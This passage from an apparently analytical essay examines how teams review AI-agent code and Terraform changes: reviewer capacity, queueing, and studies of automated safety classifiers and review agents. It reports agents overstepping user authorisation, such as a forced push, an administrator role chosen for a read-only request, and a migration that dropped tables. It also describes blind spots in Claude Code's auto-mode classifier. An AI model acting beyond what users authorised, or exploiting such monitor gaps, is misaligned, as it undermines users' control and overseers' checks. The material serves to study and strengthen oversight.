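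None of these counts measures how closely reviewers inspected a change, since both careful and careless reviewers can approve without comment. With Terraform, an engineer can read the plan and confirm the apply on HashiCorp's hosted service without writing anything in the pull request. A company can improve on the public data by logging whether each approver opened the current plan before approving it, though opening the plan doesn't prove that they read it.

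### What happened when a company tripled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

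People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages hide how much work the reviewers did. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, which gives roughly these numbers:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
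| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

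AI authorship doesn't seem to explain the lower coverage. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labeled ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

The reduced review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. From these results, He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, because the measures miss incidents and slower damage. This is a weaker claim than critics of routine approval could make, which is that the missing reviews had caught little. The measures also suit infrastructure poorly, because a revert cannot bring back a deleted database, and an overly broad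 permission may go unnoticed for months. The case also does not compare human review with no review, because automated reviewers had taken over much of the work.

In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, human comments also failed to keep up with the amount of code. By June 2026, reviewers were commenting on AI-assisted changes at 36% of the early 2024 rate per thousand lines, and on other changes at 46% of that rate. More verbose code could explain some of the drop, since a reviewer who makes the same three comments on twice as many lines comments at half the rate.

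### A queue of Terraform plans

Suppose a company's approvers have a combined 240 minutes a day to review infrastructure changes, and a proper review of a plan takes 12 minutes, so they can clear 20 plans a day. If people and agents propose 40, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a five-day week, 100 plans are waiting, and a new one will wait five working days for review. To clear all 40 each day, the approvers could spend only six minutes on each.

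In general, if *n* plans arrive each day, the approvers have *T* minutes a day and each plan takes *m* minutes, then an overloaded queue grows like this:

backlog after *d* days = *d* × (*n* − *T*/*m*)

Delays in approving infrastructure changes create more review work. While a plan is in the queue, colleagues apply other changes, so Terraform may have to compute a new plan that someone must review again. If one plan in four needs a second full review, the average review time rises to 15 minutes per change and the approvers clear only 16 changes a day.

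A team shouldn't aim to fill all 240 minutes, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from proposal to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals) days. With capacity for 20 plans a day, the average is a quarter of a day at 16 arrivals, half a day at 18, and a whole day at 19.

Halving the review time keeps the queue short but could let more harmful changes through. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful, and approvers stop 80% of these in 12-minute reviews but only 60% in six-minute ones (these figures are invented). With 12-minute reviews of 20 plans a day over 250 working days, they would see 50 harmful plans a year and miss ten. With six-minute reviews of 40 plans a day, they would see 100 and miss 40, which is four times as many misses for twice the volume.

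The public data suggest that waiting times have risen. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For people's pull requests, it rose from about five hours to eight. Longer waits could come from longer queues or more careful reading, and the timestamps don't show which. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals increased and repeat reviewers of agents' work became more likely to approve it, which looks more like shorter reviews.

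*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners with code review experience, apparently the same survey as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent thought it unfair and unsustainable for an author to save ten minutes by taking up an hour of the reviewer's time.

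### Limits on open changes

A team can limit how many changes are open at once. If a company that can review 20 plans a day allows 20 open pull requests, an agent can't open another until somebody merges or closes one. The excess work stays on the task list, where it takes up no review time and has no plan that could go out of date.

Of the 171 usable proposals for team rules in the survey, 17.5% included some control on volume. One respondent suggested a soft limit on how many AI-authored pull requests a contributor can have open, and others wanted people to discuss an issue before sending code.

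A limit that applies only to accounts labelled as agents would miss most of agents' work. In the infrastructure data from Barrak and colleagues, undisclosed agent pull requests outnumber disclosed ones by 2.6 to one. Limits per contributor also fail if 30 developers each stay within their allowance but together submit more than two approvers can review. A single limit for each approval queue, whoever wrote the changes, is safer.

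Any limit on the number of pull requests also encourages agents to submit larger ones. An agent with one free slot might combine a database upgrade with a tag change and a new network rule, and reviewers are most likely to miss something in a long, mixed plan like this. The team also needs a size limit, perhaps based on the number of plan entries left after a program groups identical ones. It should reserve a few slots for urgent work so that a fix for an open firewall does not wait behind changes to cost labels.

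The main objection to limits on agent changes is that they give up some of the speed for which the company adopted agents. But if the company insists on a proper human review of every change, reviewing time already limits its output. It can pay for more reviewing time, up to the 480 minutes a day that 40 plans need at 12 minutes each, or it can require human approval only for dangerous changes. If rules safely cleared half of the 40 plans, the rest would need 240 minutes, which is just what the approvers have.

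### Evidence from the author

A team can also reduce review time per plan by having authors do more of the preparation. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a pull request lacks a rationale, adequate testing or a person who will take responsibility for it. About two-thirds of respondents wanted tests or other automated checks to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-authored change. Almost as many said they would defer a change with a vague, generic description, and half would defer a very large one that the author had not split up.

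In a third of the proposals for team rules, respondents asked for evidence suited to the type of change. One respondent, for example, wanted a database migration to come with the table size, the query plan, and a note on how to roll back.

The company could require the author of any plan that replaces a database to name a recent snapshot, give the date of the last successful restore, and list the steps for moving the data. Nobody could list those steps for the one-line encryption change to the order database, because it has none. The author or the agent would then discover the problem before the approver reviewed the plan.

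Some claims about a change are easier to prove for infrastructure than for program code. Survey respondents were especially wary of AI-authored refactoring that supposedly leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The true effect of authorship may be smaller, because the survey always asked about people first and worded the AI question differently. With Terraform, a program can confirm that a refactoring plan adds, changes and destroys nothing. That would remove much of the doubt in seconds, provided that the plan covers the whole project and uses the right state.

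Written explanations are less reliable evidence. An agent can easily produce three pages of confident rationale, which the approver then also has to read. The team should ask for short answers and links to original records, such as the backup service's log, and have a program reject pull requests that lack them.

Even good evidence may not speed up review enough. If it cut the average review from 12 minutes to eight, the approvers in the example could review 30 of the 40 plans that arrive each day.

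The developer who invoked the agent should also read the plan before asking anyone else to. If 20 developers each propose two plans a day and spend 12 minutes reading each one, this takes each developer 24 minutes a day and uses none of the approvers' 240 minutes. This cannot replace independent approval, but it should catch many of the plans that an approver would otherwise read and send back.

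## Whether automated reviewers catch what people miss

An automated reviewer can read 4,000 plans a day without a queue forming. If it also catches more harmful changes than people do, supporters of human approval of every change have to rely mainly on other arguments, such as accountability. If it misses the same changes as people, a company gains little by adding it to human review.

### Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands

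Claude Code, the agent Grigorev used, normally asked users for permission before it ran commands. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands instead, and it blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

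The central experiment used 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one normal permission prompt. (Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.) The classifier then judged the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
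| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The experiment compared people and the classifier only on dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives a false alarm rate of 0.4%, based on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. It also reports a harder test, in which the classifier missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

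In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite shared history. These cases are more like infrastructure accidents than a planted command is, because the dangerous step follows plausibly from the task.

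### Permission prompts and work plans

Anthropic's production data show that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the work plans that Claude presents before starting a task. These rates don't measure how many harmful actions people catch, and a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Still, the gap shows that people who approve nearly every permission prompt don't approve everything. Users see a work plan once, it covers a whole piece of work, and they probably have an opinion about what it proposes. A permission prompt interrupts them for approval of a single step, perhaps the sixtieth that day, in work they may not be following closely.

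A Terraform plan describes a whole change and arrives when there is a real decision to make, but it can also contain hundreds of repetitive entries, and an engineer may approve several plans a day. The production data therefore suggest asking approvers to decide on a few complete changes rather than on every command. The data don't show whether those approvers would notice that a plan deletes a database.

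Anthropic also compared harm in the two modes by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model found harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

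This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic does not report. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, the published rates would mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven automatic ones, so auto mode would have done no better.

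### From single commands to Terraform plans

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and no outside group has repeated the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the content an agent reads.

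The testers had less to lose than a real approver. They worked in an environment built for the study, with no customers and no data of their own, and some may reasonably have thought that nothing they approved there could matter. An engineer who would have to restore the order database at night has a stronger reason to read the prompt, so the testers' low score is a poor estimate of what such an engineer would catch.

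A more important difference is what the reviewer can see. The text of the planted commands showed that they were dangerous, whereas `terraform apply` is the same command whether it will add a cost label or replace the order database. In the design that Anthropic described in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so it would not receive a printed plan. (Anthropic leaves the output out so that hostile text in it cannot influence the classifier.) The classifier also does not check agents' edits to files inside a project, so the one-line encryption change would reach the pull request unexamined. A default rule against unauthorised production deployments might stop the apply, but it would also stop a harmless one.

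Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often this blind spot leads to harm. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless request leads an agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in this test, so the figure does not describe Anthropic's own model.

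Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the resulting changes to a model, and keeps or undoes them according to the model's decision. Harm fell to 6.9%, although the agent and the model that judged the commands were the same as before. In one task the user asked for `make migrate`, a database migration, and auto mode allowed a command that also dropped three tables. Caper reported that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

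A model that tried to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to also prevented most of the harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it was given the observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. An automated reviewer that reads only a Terraform diff also has to guess the effects. A company can't do a trial apply on its real cloud resources and then undo it, but the computed plan supplies much of the missing information, so the company should give the reviewer both the plan and the diff. Wu and colleagues took the tasks from small software projects and designed them to expose this weakness, so the rates would not carry over to Terraform.

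Automated review can still help with infrastructure. In a case Anthropic describes from its own systems, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. An approver can easily miss an overly broad permission like this in a long plan.

Even so, the August announcement recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the March post calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The experiment is strong evidence against making people approve every command an agent runs, but it provides little evidence about how well an engineer reviews a Terraform plan for a system they know.

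### Merge rates and useful comments

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury et al., 2026) compared AI agents' pull requests on GitHub by who had commented on them. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers, and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

This doesn't show that the automated reviews were worse. A pull request that interests nobody will get no human comments and will probably never be merged, however good the automated review is. The comparison also leaves out pull requests that somebody had formally approved.

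Chowdhury and colleagues then looked at the 98 pull requests that received only automated comments and were closed without being merged. They counted a comment as useful if it raised an issue such as a crash, a security fault or a performance problem, which they identified with keywords and checked by hand. In 59 of the 98, fewer than a third of the comments were useful. Noisy comments may have contributed to the pull requests not being merged, but the researchers did not count the useful comments on merged pull requests, so those comments might have been just as noisy.

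In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied an automated reviewer that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at Beko, a home appliance maker. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend varied between projects. Useful comments take time to deal with, so an automated reviewer won't necessarily shorten the queue of pull requests.

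### How many bugs review agents find

Merge rates and resolved comments measure bug detection only indirectly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, directly tests whether review agents detect bugs, using 1,000 past pull requests from 98 GitHub repositories, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were discovered only afterwards.

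In its five most important comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. The best result in February was 47.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had already passed whatever review the project gave them.

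The benchmark does not show that the agent is better than people. Human reviewers score exactly 50% because of how the researchers chose the bugs, and the benchmark excludes bugs that nobody noticed. The score also leaves out false alarms.

The agents' weaknesses matter for infrastructure. On 800 further pull requests from two large private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because agents were much better at finding bugs visible in the diff. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these repositories were visible there, compared with 46.1% on GitHub. The diff doesn't show the replacement of the order database either. Agents also did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file. They mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps involved running the code.

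People and agents tended to find different problems. Agents were relatively better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, and people at finding code that would be hard to maintain. The researchers conclude that projects could skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and they want a person to keep making the final decision on everything else.

### How a ready-made review directs attention

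If people and agents find different things, it seems natural to give the person the agent's review to start from. The experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests that this can waste the difference. Its researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had developers review them in three ways, with 24 reviews of each kind:

| Starting point | Planted faults in the final review (median) |
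| --- | --- |
| No automated review | 50% |
| A review by GPT-4 | 50% |
| A complete review, presented as automated | 100% |

The GPT-4 reviews already identified 42% of the planted faults on average, so developers who started from them added very little. These developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had already marked. Developers who started without a review found half of the faults. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that made a hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of 16.

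Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to check each point against the code.

The experiment was small, and it used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the agents in the October benchmark. A stronger model would leave fewer faults for the person to find, but it might also make the person more confident that none remain, and so contribute even less. An automated reviewer that lists five untidy settings in a Terraform plan could distract the approver from an open firewall it missed.

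### When both reviewers miss the same change

How much a second reviewer adds depends on what it catches among the changes that the other one misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated reviewer misses 20% of harmful plans and a person misses 30%. Let *m* be the automated reviewer's miss rate and *c* the share of those missed plans that the person misses too. Then:

share missed by both = *m* × *c*

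If the misses are independent, *c* is just the person's usual 30%. If they share some blind spots, it is higher:

| Share of the automated reviewer's misses that the person also misses | Missed by both, out of 100 harmful plans |
| --- | --- |
| 30% (independent) | 6 |
| 60% | 12 |
| 100% | 20 |

In the last row, the person adds nothing, although they still catch 70% of harmful plans.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of all the dangerous commands but 94.8% (110 of 116) of those that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught six, so adding a person raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few unusually deceptive ones could account for much of the overlap in misses.

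In the October benchmark, human reviewers found 50% of the bugs, and adding the best agent raised that to 82.1%. If the people and the agent had missed bugs independently, together they would have found about 86%, so their misses overlap more than chance would predict.

Reviewers can be expected to make some of the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Shared mistakes do the same damage whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a plan is hard to judge because nobody has recorded what a database is for, recording that will help more than adding a third reviewer.

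Buying an agent and its reviewer from different vendors may not prevent them from making the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

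The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Neither study involved code review, but the October benchmark included a similar test that did. On average, one review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 60.8%, slightly more than the 59.8% found by combining reviews from three models from different vendors.

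Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An automated reviewer could similarly accept a faulty Terraform change if it would have made the same mistake.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same false statement. In one benchmark task, a code comment and the pull request description both misstated the code's behaviour, and every model endorsed the faulty condition.

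Suppose an agent proposes deleting a "test" database because an old wiki page calls it disused. The automated reviewer checks the change against the same page and finds no problem. The human approver reads the agent's description, which repeats the page, and approves the deletion. Both reviews relied on the same outdated page as the agent. An outdated wiki misled an engineer at Amazon in much the same way. Looking up which services had connected to the database that week would be a better second check than having another model read the page.

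### Who should review first

A company that uses both a person and an automated reviewer has to decide which goes first. Usually the automated reviewer does, and the approver reads the plan with its comments attached. This is convenient, but it risks narrowing the approver's attention, as in the GPT-4 experiment. The researchers who ran it suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments.

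The third option is for a person to read a plan only when there is a disagreement, usually because the automated reviewer has flagged the agent's proposal. Claude Code's auto mode works partly this way. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent tries another approach or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval.

Take 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and keep the invented miss rates of 20% and 30%. Assume that the person also misses 60% of what the automated reviewer misses, and that any correct objection stops the plan. If the person sees the automated review first, suppose they find only three of its 20 misses instead of eight. Suppose also that the automated reviewer objects to 5% of harmless plans. The results are:

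| Order of work | Plans a person reads | Harmful plans stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 10,000 | 70 |
| Automated review first, then the person | 10,000 | 83 |
| Person first, then automated review | 10,000 | 88 |
| Person only when the automated reviewer objects | 575 | 80 |

With these figures, automated review with a person reading only the disputed plans stops more harm than a person working alone, and at 12 minutes a plan the reading takes 115 hours instead of 2,000. This is the best argument for replacing routine approval with automated review. Having the person review every plan first stops eight more harmful plans, but takes about 236 more hours of reading for each one. That is far too much time to spend protecting a web server that Terraform can recreate in minutes, though it may be justified for the company's only copy of its orders.

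If people read only the plans that an automated reviewer disputes, nobody checks the harmful plans it misses. If it misses 20 of every 100 harmful plans, those 20 go unread. Adding a second automated reviewer and calling a person when the two disagree helps only where their errors differ. If the second reviewer also misses 20%, independently of the first, both miss four of the 100. If it instead misses 60% of the plans the first one misses, both miss 12, and no person sees them.

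The order of automated and human review can also vary within one change. The agent that wrote the change can get an automated review and fix any problems it finds before opening the pull request. A fresh automated review, like the security scan, stays hidden until the approver has recorded a decision, and the approver has to answer any objection before the change is applied. The program-generated list of deletions can be visible from the start because it contains no judgment about whether the plan is safe.
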